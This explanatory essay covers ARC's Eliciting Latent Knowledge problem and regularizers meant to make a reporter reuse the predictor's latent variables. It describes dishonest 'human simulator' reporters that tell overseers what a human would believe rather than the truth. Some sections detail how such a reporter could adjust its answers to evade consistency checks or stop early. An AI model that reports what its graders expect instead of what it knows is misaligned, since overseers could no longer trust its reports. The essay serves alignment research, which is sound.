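# Regularizers that make a reporter reuse the predictor's own latent variables

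## The predictor, the reporter, and two ways of answering

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in this form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. They explored at length an approach that uses regularizers, which are penalties added to the training objective to favor one way of answering over another when both fit the training data equally well. The developer wants the system to answer by reusing what it has already computed about the world, rather than by working out what a human would believe and reporting that.

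### The vault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators. Stopping a sophisticated robbery takes combinations of actuators too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure executes the plan whose predicted footage gets the highest rating from that model.

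The search therefore optimizes footage, and good footage does not guarantee a safe diamond. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, can rate as well as a plan that stops the thief. People cannot tell these plans apart by reading them, because they are too complicated to follow. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor. They also consider it dangerous if people must keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

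The predictor has information the people lack. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because someone is going to tamper with the camera, its internal computation must contain some trace of the tampering. The predictor's latent variables are the internal quantities that represent such unobserved facts. ARC proposes training a second component, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" whenever the diamond is gone, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

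Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the theft, although they don't formally define knowledge. Two of their informal criteria concern the mechanism: some feature of the predictor's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that correlation makes the forecasts accurate. They consider only plain questions about concrete things, such as whether a diamond is in a room.

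Training the reporter requires labelled answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. For example, people could label videos of a weak AI operating the vault, where any tampering it attempts would be obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

### Two Bayes nets

To see how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues fix a test case in which the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain quantities, its nodes, with arrows running from each quantity to those that depend directly on it. Every node carries a rule that gives the probability of each of its values once the values of the nodes pointing to it are known. Multiplying the rules together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. A miniature net for the vault might have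 three nodes, for a theft (S), for faked footage (F) and for footage that shows a diamond (V):

P(S, F, V) = P(S) × P(F | S) × P(V | S, F)

Inference runs the net backwards, from an observation to its probable causes. Suppose that in a human's net, theft has a probability of 10%, a thief has a 1% chance of faking the footage, and the camera shows a diamond whenever the diamond is there or the footage is fake. A human who sees a diamond on video puts the probability of theft at 0.001 / (0.9 + 0.001), or about 0.1%. This calculation is easy with three nodes, but inference in a large net can take an enormous amount of computation, because it amounts to finding the best explanation for what one has seen.

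In ARC's test case, the predictor fixes the nodes for the past footage and the plan, computes the joint distribution of all the other nodes, and outputs a distribution over the later footage. The human who labels the training data uses a different net. They see the past footage, the plan and the later footage, infer the remaining nodes, and answer from whichever of those nodes the question is about.

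The two nets may contain different nodes. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement that followed the report, attributes all of ARC's counterexamples to an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts the predictor and the human use to describe the world. The predictor's net accurately reflects features of reality that the human's net lacks, even after the human has had as much help from AI assistants as the computing budget allows. A predictor might track atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast social events from large-scale regularities that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which people would not recognize the predictor's working parts as abstractions at all.

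With the two nets, we can state exactly what each reporter does. We write z for the predictor's latent variables and Q for the step in which a human reads an answer off the nodes of the human's net.

- Direct translator: answer = Q(f(z)), where f is a set of functions that compute the value of each human node from some of the predictor's nodes.
- Human simulator: answer = Q(I(past footage, plan, predicted footage)), where I is the human's own inference procedure.

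As an example of f, suppose the human has a node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the vault", "inside the robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is at that point. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and looks up which of the human's options covers those coordinates. The human simulator ignores these nodes. It takes the plan and the past and predicted footage, and fills in the location as a human would after seeing them. If a plan ends in a theft hidden by faked footage, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator, using the miniature net above, answers with 99.9% confidence that it is there.

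Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no general account of what makes f correct. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each somehow corresponds to reality, so translation should go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. To find counterexamples, they need only cases in which the right translation is clear, and they work one out in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor has a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The humans observe only the number of live cells in blocks of 1000 by 1000, and they explain the changing counts by a handful of objects, one of which has size five and moves diagonally. When asked how likely this object is to be at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the predictor's probability for every history in which the corresponding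 five-cell pattern is there. The human simulator instead reduces each history to block counts and reports what a human would infer from them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under graded levels of oversight, still uses these two names to describe ELK.

### Why correct labels do not separate them

The human's conclusions are correct on the training cases, because people chose those cases for being easy. The human simulator answers correctly by reproducing these conclusions, and the direct translator also answers correctly because the predictor models the situation correctly. A loss that depends only on the answers is therefore the same for both reporters, and the data don't determine which one training will find.

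Mistakes in the labels make matters worse because they always favour the simulator, which reproduces the human's error, while the translator is penalized for giving the true answer. Christiano and colleagues set label errors aside as the more tractable difficulty. They suggest penalizing a reporter only for answers that a human confidently judges worse than some alternative, training an AI critic to point out where a label might be wrong, and rechecking the few data points that most influence the result. They also expect any method that favours the translator on perfect data to tolerate a small rate of error.

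Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the training set-up as a causal influence diagram, which adds nodes for decisions and rewards to a causal graph such as a Bayes net. Their counterpart to the human simulator is the "evaluation simulator", an agent whose answers match the best guess of whatever mechanism grades it. They prove that if the grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent (one that acts optimally under any shift in its environment) is the evaluation simulator. If the grader would make mistakes only outside training, a training strategy that is indifferent between capable agents may still produce the evaluation simulator.

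The proofs assume that the agent and its developers share one set of variables, so the problem arises even without an ontology mismatch. The second theorem applies only to strategies that are indifferent between capable agents, so it leaves open whether a strategy that ranks them by their internal structure could succeed.

Better labels seem unlikely to suffice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered having the person who planned the tampering supply the labels, giving the labellers AI assistants, and having people adopt a better model of the world found by machine learning. In the first two cases, a reporter that simulates the better-informed human also fits the improved labels. In the third, the better model may contain no node for "diamond", and it is then unclear how anyone could use it to produce labels. ARC therefore told contestants that a solution would probably need a loss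 term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

### Adding a penalty

The general form of such a loss, for a reporter r, is

L(r) = A(r) + λ × R(r)

A(r) is the answer loss, which measures how badly r does on the training questions. R(r) is the penalty, a number that depends on how r arrives at its answers: on its parameters, its running time, or the parts of the predictor it reads. The positive constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Subtracting the direct translator's loss from the human simulator's gives

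L(simulator) − L(translator) = [A(simulator) − A(translator)] + λ × [R(simulator) − R(translator)]

With error-free data the first bracket is zero, so whichever of the two reporters has the smaller penalty also has the smaller total loss, for any positive λ. If labelling errors give the simulator an advantage of ε in answer loss, the translator has the smaller total loss only when λ times its advantage in penalty exceeds ε. A developer cannot simply raise λ until that happens, because when λ is large enough, a reporter that answers badly but has a smaller penalty will have a lower total loss than either of them.

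The regularizer must also favor the honest reporter over every dishonest reporter that fits the training data. The plain human simulator is only one of these, and a penalty that rules it out may still select a hybrid that translates when translation is easy and takes a shortcut otherwise.

In several proposals, R measures which of the predictor's contents a reporter reuses. The direct translator reads the predictor's variables about the world, such as the diamond's position, so a good regularizer should penalize their use only lightly. The human simulator needs the predicted observations, which come last in the predictor's computation, so heavy reliance on them is suspect. The predictor may also contain a human model, meaning some representation of how people reason and answer, because it has to forecast scenes with people in them. A reporter that reuses this model (weight sharing) can simulate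 a human without learning how humans think, so reliance on it is suspect too. Neither kind of reliance proves dishonesty, because an honest answer to "What will the camera show?" depends on the predicted footage, and an honest answer about a guard's intentions depends on what the predictor represents about the guard.

### Why the simplest reporter may be the wrong one

The most familiar regularizers favour simple reporters, regardless of what those reporters reuse. Weight decay, for example, makes R the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. There is a decent argument that this would be enough to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator must contain the entire human model, including every concept and the relations among them, as well as a procedure for inference. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's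 variables. The gap widens if one trains a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, because the translator then needs only the few definitions that bear on diamonds and places, while the simulator still needs the whole human model.

The counterexample depends on how the simulator and the translator grow in complexity. The simulator's complexity depends on the human's net, the inference procedure and the means of extracting the footage from the predictor, none of which has to grow when the predictor's net becomes larger or stranger. The translator's complexity depends on the distance between the two nets, and nobody has shown that this complexity has an upper limit. Once the nets are far enough apart, the translator is more complex than the simulator, even for a single question, and the penalty then selects the simulator.

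Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that reasons in terms of physics and a human who asks how many people are in the room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor works with rigid bodies, and it gets longer as the predictor moves to molecules, then atoms, then fields. They grant that the example is unrealistic and that the translation cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity. But other kinds of mismatch might have the same effect, and they find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing deep networks.

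In the Game of Life example, the direct translator must store the cell pattern that corresponds to each human object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator must store the rules by which the objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that these rules grow in complexity more slowly than the number of cells. Simulation is therefore simpler for large enough objects.

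The counterexample undermines the original argument for the simplicity penalty only when the predictor's concepts differ greatly from human ones. The argument still holds when they are close, but it no longer assures us that the penalty will keep working as predictors grow, because the ontology mismatch adds to the translator's complexity and not to the simulator's. Penalizing computation instead of complexity faces a similar but less decisive objection, since the predictor has already done computationally intensive inference that a translator can reuse.

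### What a counterexample proves

This pattern of proposal and refutation is ARC's method, which Christiano and colleagues describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world, specifying how the predictor works and how the humans answer questions. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the strategy might select instead. The builder can reply that the world is inconsistent or that the strategy would select the honest reporter. If the reply fails, a single plausible case defeats the strategy, however unusual it is.

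The breaker must also choose a case where the dishonest answer is unambiguously wrong and concerns something concrete, and where the predictor has the relevant information. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because the right answer would be unclear.

Christiano explains why he works this way in his essay *My research methodology*. Finding one story of how an algorithm could fail is easier than fully describing how it behaves in practice, and simple cases are fair tests of a method that has to work everywhere. A strategy that survives these tests may also work for future systems whose design nobody can yet foresee. The stories must be plausible, which excludes some of them. Christiano had to withdraw one in which a model predicts the world by simulating low-level physics in detail, because the simulation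 would have to include the computer running it. He then revised the story so that the model reasons partly by heuristics, using concepts that are lower-level than human ones or simply alien to humans.

The standard does not measure how often the failures would occur. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that its own counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano accepts that real neural networks would not learn the tidy procedures in his stories, but he replies that capable models will probably include steps resembling them, and that he has seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is messy. This judgement about future systems has little experimental support. It may well be right, but a penalty that fails on paper could still succeed on every predictor anyone actually trains. ARC's practical advice allows for that possibility. If Christiano and his colleagues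 were asked to manage a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters under different combinations of penalties, including several that their own counterexamples defeat, and would treat a plan as problematic if any reporter described tampering.

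## Penalizing the recomputation of what the predictor already knows

A penalty on computation time sets R(r) to the amount of computation the reporter r uses to answer one question. Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode times the reporter as it answers and includes the elapsed time in the loss. A real implementation would instead calculate the amount of computation from the network's architecture and input, so that the penalty is differentiable. The reporter's parameters must also affect how long it runs, since otherwise every reporter would receive the same penalty. A cruder option would be a hard limit on computation.

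Only the reporter's own work counts. The predictor has to run anyway to make its forecast, so a reporter can read the results for free and pays only for what it works out itself. The argument that this favors the direct translator has four premises:

- The predictor has already done difficult inference about the world, because accurate forecasts depend on it.
- The direct translator can look up the results of that inference cheaply.
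- The human simulator cannot use those results. It has to infer the state of the human's net from the footage, which means working through the entire net even when the question is simple.
- The training questions make this inference difficult enough to affect the loss.

ARC constructed its test case so that the predictor is guaranteed to do the inference. It is much less certain how much computation the lookup takes or how hard the simulator's task is.

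### The price of a lookup

Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor whose net has 10^13 nodes. Answering almost any question about a net that large might require the translator to process many nodes, which takes a lot of computation even if the work per node is trivial. Locating the diamond could require this. If the predictor has one node per point in space, a vault ten meters on a side, mapped to the nearest millimeter, takes up 10^12 nodes. A translator that scans them all does at least 10^12 operations. One that starts at the pedestal would usually do far fewer, but a messier predictor might not store the relevant facts in such a convenient place.

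If the simulator used a fixed amount of computation, the penalty would fail for the same reason as the penalty on complexity. With a large enough predictor, translation would take more computation than simulation, even if the translator used only 0.1% as much as the predictor.

ARC's human simulator does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net, and real inference problems can be arbitrarily hard, so it can keep improving its answers by using more computation. A bigger predictor gives the translator better inference to reuse without extra computation, while the simulator has to do its own. The computation a translator saves therefore has no obvious limit as predictors grow, whereas the complexity it saves stays the same.

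### Questions that are too easy and questions that are too hard

The simulator can also stop early and accept some mistakes. Let e(t) be its average answer loss after t steps of inference, e* the translator's answer loss, and T the number of steps that translation takes. The translator has the smaller total loss only if

e* + λT < the smallest value of e(t) + λt, over all t

Suppose that a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, each step of computation adds λ = 10^-9, and translation takes a million steps, so the translator's penalty is 0.001. If the simulator needs 10^8 steps to get the answer right, its penalty is 0.1, and the translator has a much lower loss. If the simulator needs only 10^4 steps, its penalty is 0.00001, and the regularizer favors dishonesty. If translation took 10^10 steps, the translator's penalty would be 10, and even a reporter that always answered wrongly would have a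 lower loss.

Easy questions are therefore a serious problem. If the simulator could do exact inference in the human's net on every training question, it would again need a fixed amount of computation, which a large predictor's translator would eventually exceed. Christiano and colleagues think exact inference is implausible in general, because the real world contains inference problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. In their extreme case, an encrypted message, a reporter given only the ciphertext would have to break the cipher to infer the original text, which could take a prohibitive amount of computation.

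Such problems help the translator only if the predictor has solved them and the simulator cannot solve them with little computation. If the predictor cannot break the cipher either, its latent variables don't contain the message, and the translator has nothing to look up. Both reporters then have to guess, and they get the same answer loss. The people labelling the data may not know what the message says either, in which case they wouldn't include the question. Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training data would contain enough questions that meet both conditions, since a simulator might get a perfect score without solving a hard problem.

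### A worked example in the Game of Life

ARC works through the computational requirements in its Game of Life example. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor starts with a probability distribution over complete histories, discards the histories that contradict the observed block counts, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

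The human does much the same with cruder concepts. They divide the world into "active" regions (which grow and shrink at random), "stable" regions (which stay put), and five kinds of object. For instance, an active region emits a five-cell object that moves diagonally on 2% of steps. The human considers possible stories about these objects, discards those that don't fit the counts, and bases their answer on the rest.

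In simplified form, the two reporters work out the probability that an object is at a given place and time as follows:

```
translator(histories, question):
    pattern = cells_for(question.object)
    answer = 0
    for each history h:
        if h contains pattern at question.place, question.time:
            answer += P(h)
    return answer

simulator(histories, question):
    answer = 0
    for each history h:
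        counts = block_counts(h)
        for each object story s that fits counts:
            if s has question.object at question.place, question.time:
                answer += P(h) * P_human(s given counts)
    return answer
```

The translator and the simulator both loop over all of the predictor's histories, so the comparison depends on what they do with each one. Christiano and colleagues assume that three operations are fast: finding the cell pattern for an object, checking whether a story contains an object, and reducing a history to counts. That leaves the translator to match the pattern, which takes time proportional to the number of cells in it, and the simulator to check which stories fit the counts. Christiano and colleagues also assume that if objects are made of more cells, human observations become correspondingly coarser, and so the time for the simulator's check grows more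 slowly than the number of cells.

Suppose every object becomes ten times as wide and ten times as tall, and the blocks people can see grow by the same factors. The translator now has to match a hundred times as many cells. The simulator still has to fit the same number of counts with the same kinds of object, so its inference takes about as much computation as before. If the objects keep growing, simulation eventually becomes faster than translation.

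*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano, contains an earlier version of the example that gives a better idea of the scale. The human sees a 1000 by 1000 grid of counts, a million numbers in all, which updates once every 10^8 steps. Each count covers a block of 10^7 by 10^7 cells, or 10^14 cells.

That version also has a counterpart to camera tampering. The human relies on thick walls of "still life" (patterns that don't change) to protect a moving object. An adversary converts part of a wall into "soup", a churning mass of cells that regulates its count to look like still life. The translator should report soup, but the simulator reports an intact wall because the counts match what a human would expect from one.

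ARC's analysis of computation time shows that the time penalty could select the simulator, but some of its assumptions are questionable. Counting the live cells in a block requires looking at every cell, so reducing a history to counts takes little computation only if the predictor has already done the counting. It may well have done so, since it predicts the counts. In that case the simulator also reuses the predictor's work, and the developer has a reason to include the predictor's computation in the penalty.

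The translator may not have to match every cell, either. It could tell soup from still life by sampling a few thousand cells and checking whether any of them change. Such an approximate translator might need very little computation even for enormous objects, but it might fail on an object that differs from a harmless one in only a few cells. The simulator also needs a large constant amount of computation, because the number of possible object stories rises steeply with the length of the history. Simulation might not take less computation than translation until objects are far larger than any a developer would encounter.

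### Comparing answers across many inputs

If the training questions are too easy for a human simulator, developers could make its task harder by judging many answers together. Christiano and colleagues propose running the same predictor on many inputs and penalizing patterns in the reporter's answers that a human finds implausible. For example, two plans might have nearly identical actions and footage, but with tampering obvious in only one. A reporter that describes tampering in that plan and denies it in the other may be a human simulator.

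To turn this into a penalty, the developer chooses a quantity and lists its possible values. The reporter then selects one of these values as its answer for each of many sampled inputs, and a human scores how plausible the resulting distribution is. The simulator treats each input separately, so nothing in its method keeps its answers consistent. To make them look consistent, it might have to take other inputs into account before answering, and exponentially many of those might matter. Christiano and colleagues hope that honesty would then be the computationally easiest way to get a low loss.

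In one numerical example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. On a typical input, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans have an innocuous-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and gives tampering a 49% probability when X is present. The human can see X but doesn't know what it does, so they leave the probability at 1%.

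The human therefore expects the diamond to look safe in 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% of cases with X. According to the predictor, it will look safe in 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.51%. Whenever it does look safe, the human simulator works backwards in the human's net and finds two equally good explanations:

P(tampering, given that it looks safe) = 0.01 / 0.0199 = 50.25%

P(both, given that it looks safe) = 0.0001 / 0.0199 = 0.50%

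The diamond's being safe also has a probability of 50.25%. Multiplying these figures by 49.51% gives the simulator's answers over all inputs with X.

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 24.9% |
| Diamond is safe | 1% | 24.9% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.2% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the overall probability that the simulator reports both tampering and a safe diamond, but that figure applies only to inputs on which the diamond looks safe. The overall probability is 0.25%, which makes the pattern slightly more suspicious. Tampering and safety almost never occur together in the simulator's answers, with a correlation of about −0.32, while in the translator's they are independent.

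The negative correlation comes from reasoning backwards from the footage. Once tampering explains why the diamond looks safe, we no longer need to suppose that the vault also stopped the robber. A human who notices that X makes the diamond look safe much more often can infer that X helps with either tampering or protection, but neither effect would make tampering and protection negatively correlated.

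In general, if the human treats the two causes as independent, the simulator's probability for both is the independent value multiplied by P_H / P_AI, where P_H and P_AI are the human's and the predictor's probabilities that the diamond looks safe, given X. In the example this ratio is 0.0199 / 0.4951, or about 1/25. If the predictor's probability were lower than the human's, the correlation would be positive instead. A developer can therefore work out which sign is suspicious by asking the reporter about all 16 yes-or-no combinations of X, tampering, actual safety and apparent safety.

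### Passing the checks with a smaller model

Once developers penalize these correlations, a dishonest reporter can do better by correcting them. In the procedure Christiano and colleagues describe, the reporter starts with the human simulator's answers and searches for sets of properties, such as X, tampering and safety, whose simulated answers would be suspiciously correlated. It then adjusts its answers to push the correlation the other way, without changing what they imply about the footage. It repeats this until the gain from looking consistent outweighs the loss from no longer matching the human's answers exactly.

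In the tampering example, the reporter could assign a probability of 28.9% to tampering, 28.9% to safety, and 8.4% to both occurring together. Tampering and safety would then be independent, and the diamond would still look safe in 49.5% of cases. The reporter would pass this check while describing the diamond as safe about 29 times as often as the translator does.

To make the adjustment, the reporter needs a rough estimate of how far the human's expectations about X are from the predictor's. It could get one by running the predictor on several inputs with X, but that takes a lot of computation if the predictor is large. The reporter could instead use a model of intermediate size. Christiano and colleagues suggest a human net of size N, an intermediate model of size 2N and a predictor of size 10^12 N. An error that the intermediate model reveals in the human's expectations is probably real,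 and the computation needed to find it doesn't depend on the predictor.

The intermediate model doesn't have to be very accurate. If it estimated that the diamond would look safe in 40% of cases with X, instead of the predictor's 49.5%, a reporter that adjusted its answers to fit the estimate would still weaken the correlation from −0.32 to about −0.07.

If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a million runs of the intermediate model take as much compute as one pass over 2 × 10^6 N nodes. A translator that reads the whole predictor uses 500,000 times as much. But if the translator needs to read only one node in ten million, it reads 10^5 N nodes and uses less compute than the million runs. So the counterexample works only if the intermediate model is useful and the translator has to read a substantial part of the predictor. Either condition is plausible, but nobody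 has shown that both would hold for a realistic predictor.

A reporter may also be able to cheat with less computation by simulating the human on questions that people can answer and making up a coherent world for the rest. Making up that world takes some computation, so the checks still help the translator, but the coherent world that takes the least computation may not be the real one. Putting more weight on the checks could backfire if a made-up world looks more plausible to a human than the truth does.

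Christiano and colleagues suspect that some method of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They expect that in some possible worlds such a method would be quick to find, because looking consistent depends mostly on the human's model. However, they describe this argument as "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give translation a large computational advantage.

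They also think penalties that only partly work could be useful. They consider it plausible, but less likely than not, that better versions of these penalties would force a typical dishonest reporter to do something like direct translation internally, while also using shortcuts that sometimes give bad answers. Developers could then try to learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces and use only the translation.

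### Lookup tables and circuit size

A strong enough penalty on time can also select a reporter that neither translates nor simulates. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay on whether a preference for fast algorithms makes AI systems safer, points out that the fastest way to answer a fixed set of questions may be to memorize the answers in a table. Such a table is useless for new questions. To rule it out, the developer has to penalize complexity as well, which may favor the simulator because it is less complex than the translator. The essay is therefore more skeptical of computation penalties than ARC is, but does not dismiss them.

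The essay illustrates the problem with spheres bouncing in a box. If the spheres collide only with their neighbors during training, the fastest model checks only for collisions between neighbors, and it fails when the spheres begin to mix. The essay argues that sufficiently varied training data would prevent this. One reader objected that a lookup table isn't always the fastest option. In an electronic circuit, looking up one of n entries takes a number of successive steps proportional to log n, while checking whether a number is odd takes a single step. The author answered that realistic tasks are unlikely to be so simple.

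For these reasons, the essay favors penalizing circuit size. A Boolean circuit computes its output with logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. Each gate adds to both the computation and the description of the circuit, so a large lookup table incurs a large penalty even if each lookup is fast. The developer doesn't have to choose how to weigh speed against simplicity, because counting gates already sets the weighting. There is no known reason why this weighting should favor the direct translator, though the essay also finds no strong reason why it shouldn't.

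Penalizing a circuit's depth (the longest chain of gates between input and output) would work differently. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of these arguments, explains that the outcome then depends on how much each reporter reduces its loss for the computation it uses, relative to its complexity. Without careful adjustment, training could favor the human simulator.

An additional term would make circuit size more favorable to the translator. For each reporter, the developer finds the smallest substitute for the predictor with which the reporter still answers the training questions correctly, and subtracts the substitute's size from the reporter's. The translator does little work of its own and has to find each answer where the predictor stores it, so it needs more or less the whole predictor. A simulator that borrows the predictor's model of humans needs only that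 model. Writing c for the number of gates, the translator wins if

c(translator) − c(predictor) < c(simulator) − c(human model)

or, equivalently, if

c(translator) < c(simulator) + c(rest of the predictor)

Suppose the simulator has 10^9 gates and the translator 10^10. Penalizing size alone favors the simulator. Adding the extra term favors the translator if the rest of the predictor has 10^11 gates, but still favors the simulator if the rest has only 10^9. The term therefore helps most when the predictor is large compared with the translator, and helps little if a small predictor needs a very large translator. The calculation assumes that the simulator doesn't check which predictor it is attached to.

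The experimental evidence on speed penalties is indirect, and none of it comes from training reporters. *Musings on the Speed Prior* cites "double descent", a pattern in which a neural network does especially badly on new data when it is only just large enough to fit its training data. If size is a fair measure of computation, selecting the fastest model that fits the training data would produce such a network. But networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, which suggests that a penalty on depth might do less harm.

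### What the training questions would have to contain

Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility of "a clever dataset" on which answering honestly takes the least computation. It would need questions that are hard to answer from the footage but whose answers the predictor must already compute to forecast well. The labels would also have to be correct, which is difficult because people normally label only what they can understand.

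One way around this might be to stage situations where someone already knows the answer. A crew could hide the diamond by an elaborate route and leave only faint, scattered clues on camera. If the diamond reappears later, the predictor has to infer where it has been, while the crew can label its location without any inference. A simulator that starts from the footage would have to infer the location from the clues.

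ARC requires translation to save more time than any other change to the simulator, so the hard inference has to concern the facts that people care about, including whether the cameras are working properly. If the dataset contained hard puzzles but only easy questions about theft, the fastest reporter might read the predictor's solutions to the puzzles and simulate a human whenever someone asked about the diamond. The questions would also have to vary enough that a table of memorized answers wouldn't help.

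Finally, the questions would have to become harder as predictors grow. A translator for a larger predictor may have to read more nodes, and the penalty favors honesty only if the simulator's inference takes more computation than that reading. But the crew can stage only situations people know how to arrange, and these may stop being difficult for a simulator long before the computation needed for translation stops growing.

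## Penalizing dependence on predicted observations

The plain time penalty lets the reporter read any of the predictor's variables without penalty, including the predicted footage. This helps the human simulator, which needs the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing dependence on it. The predictor computes the footage last, downstream of the nodes for the diamond, so a penalty that increases for variables further downstream should fall most heavily on the simulator.

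### Charging for what the reporter reads

For each question, the reporter chooses a set S of the predictor's activations (the numbers a network computes internally). Its penalty is

R(r) = C_predictor(S) + C_reporter

C_predictor(S) is all the computation the predictor needs to produce the activations in S. C_reporter is the computation the reporter then does. The penalty applies to each question separately, so training favors reporters with a low average penalty. Christiano and colleagues compare this to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a neural network and preferring the heads that branch off early.

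The penalty has to count both the reporter's computation and the predictor's. Suppose the whole forecast takes 100 units of computation, and the first 50 establish whether a robber takes the diamond. If the developer penalizes only the reporter's computation, the simulator can use the footage without being penalized for the computation that produced it. If the developer penalizes only the predictor's computation, any reporter can reduce its penalty to zero by reading only the initial inputs and random numbers, which take no computation to produce, and computing the rest itself. When both count, the footage adds about 100 units to the penalty whichever component computes it.

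The combined penalty also behaves differently as predictors grow. In the counterexample to the plain time penalty, a bigger predictor meant more work for the translator and none for the simulator. Now the simulator pays for the entire forecast. Write D for the computation the predictor does after it has worked out the fact in question, t for the translator's own work, and s for the simulator's inference in the human's net. Both reporters pay for everything up to that fact, so the translator has the smaller penalty if

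t < D + s

For a theft early in a long video, D is most of the forecast's computation, so translation would need an extreme amount of computation to exceed it. For a question about the last moment of the video, D is little more than the step that turns latent variables into images. A translator that has to process much of the predictor's net could then score worse than even the plain simulator. This could happen in the worst case, because the Alignment Research Center asked contestants to assume that a single human node can depend on a constant fraction of the predictor's net, however large the net is.

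### Supplying only the random inputs

Keeping track of which activations a reporter reads would be awkward, and the implementation that Christiano and colleagues give avoids it. Their predictor is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to explain each observation by a set of latent variables z and to reconstruct the observation from them. It generates the latent variables one at a time, each from the earlier ones and a fresh random number. A simple rule of this kind is

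z_i = μ_i + σ_i × ε_i

where ε_i is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and the network computes μ_i and σ_i from the past footage, the plan and the latent variables before z_i. Once we know ε, the past footage and the plan, all of z follows, but somebody still has to do the computation.

The reporter receives ε instead of z. If it wants the fiftieth latent variable, it must first recompute whichever of the other forty-nine go into it. All the work is now the reporter's own, so an ordinary time penalty covers both charges:

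```
loss(reporter):
    before, plan, after = a training example
    question = one a human can answer with confidence
    z = latent state inferred from before, plan and after
    ε = noise from which the predictor would have produced z
    answer, work = run reporter on (question, ε, before, plan)
    return answer_loss(answer) + λ * work
```

The fourth step of this version differs from the original pseudocode, which takes ε from the network that infers z. That network uses the later footage as input and the reporter does not, so the reporter could not rebuild z from ε. Giving the reporter the later footage would fix this but defeat the purpose, because the simulator would again be given its main input. The developer can instead compute from z the noise that the prediction network would have needed to produce it, ε_i = (z_i − μ_i) / σ_i, using values of μ_i and σ_i that don't depend on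 the later footage.

The penalty also relies on the predictor generating its latent variables in causal order. In the test case's Bayes nets, the arrows lead from the robbery to the footage. A trained network might use another order, for instance by first determining roughly what the camera will show and then filling in an explanation. It could still predict well, but what the camera shows would be upstream of the theft, and the penalty would favor the wrong reporter.

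### The screen that rips

When the predictor works forwards in time, the penalty has the intended effect. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber tampers with the camera by putting up a fake screen that shows an intact room, steals the diamond and leaves. Much later the screen rips, and people watching the video realize what happened.

Suppose someone asks whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has predicted that the robber takes it. The human simulator has to report what a person would conclude from the complete video, which depends on whether the screen rips, so it also needs the rest of the forecast, and this increases its penalty. Both reporters give the same correct answer, but the translator has the smaller penalty. In general, to answer a question about time T, the translator has to run the predictor only up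 to T, while the simulator has to run it to the end of the video.

### When the belief is settled before the fact

The example depends on the simulator's having to wait. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a simulator that has learned not to.

If the predictor is very large, each additional node takes many operations to compute, so a reporter should read gradually from the beginning and stop when the expected improvement in its answer is less than λ times the expected computation needed to continue. It should also look for arguments that the answer is already certain. For example, it might run a faster, less accurate simulation of the remaining events and stop if the result is clear enough. If finishing the forecast would take 10^12 operations and a search for such an argument has a 1% chance of making that unnecessary, the search is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 10^10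 operations.

An honest reporter would look only for arguments about the diamond, and would answer "yes" if it could show early on that the diamond will stay in the room. A dishonest reporter can answer "yes" when it shows either that the diamond will stay or that the human will believe it is there, so it will sometimes finish sooner. It can stop even sooner by showing only that the human is very unlikely to become confident that the diamond is gone, because the training loss penalizes only answers that a human confidently rejects.

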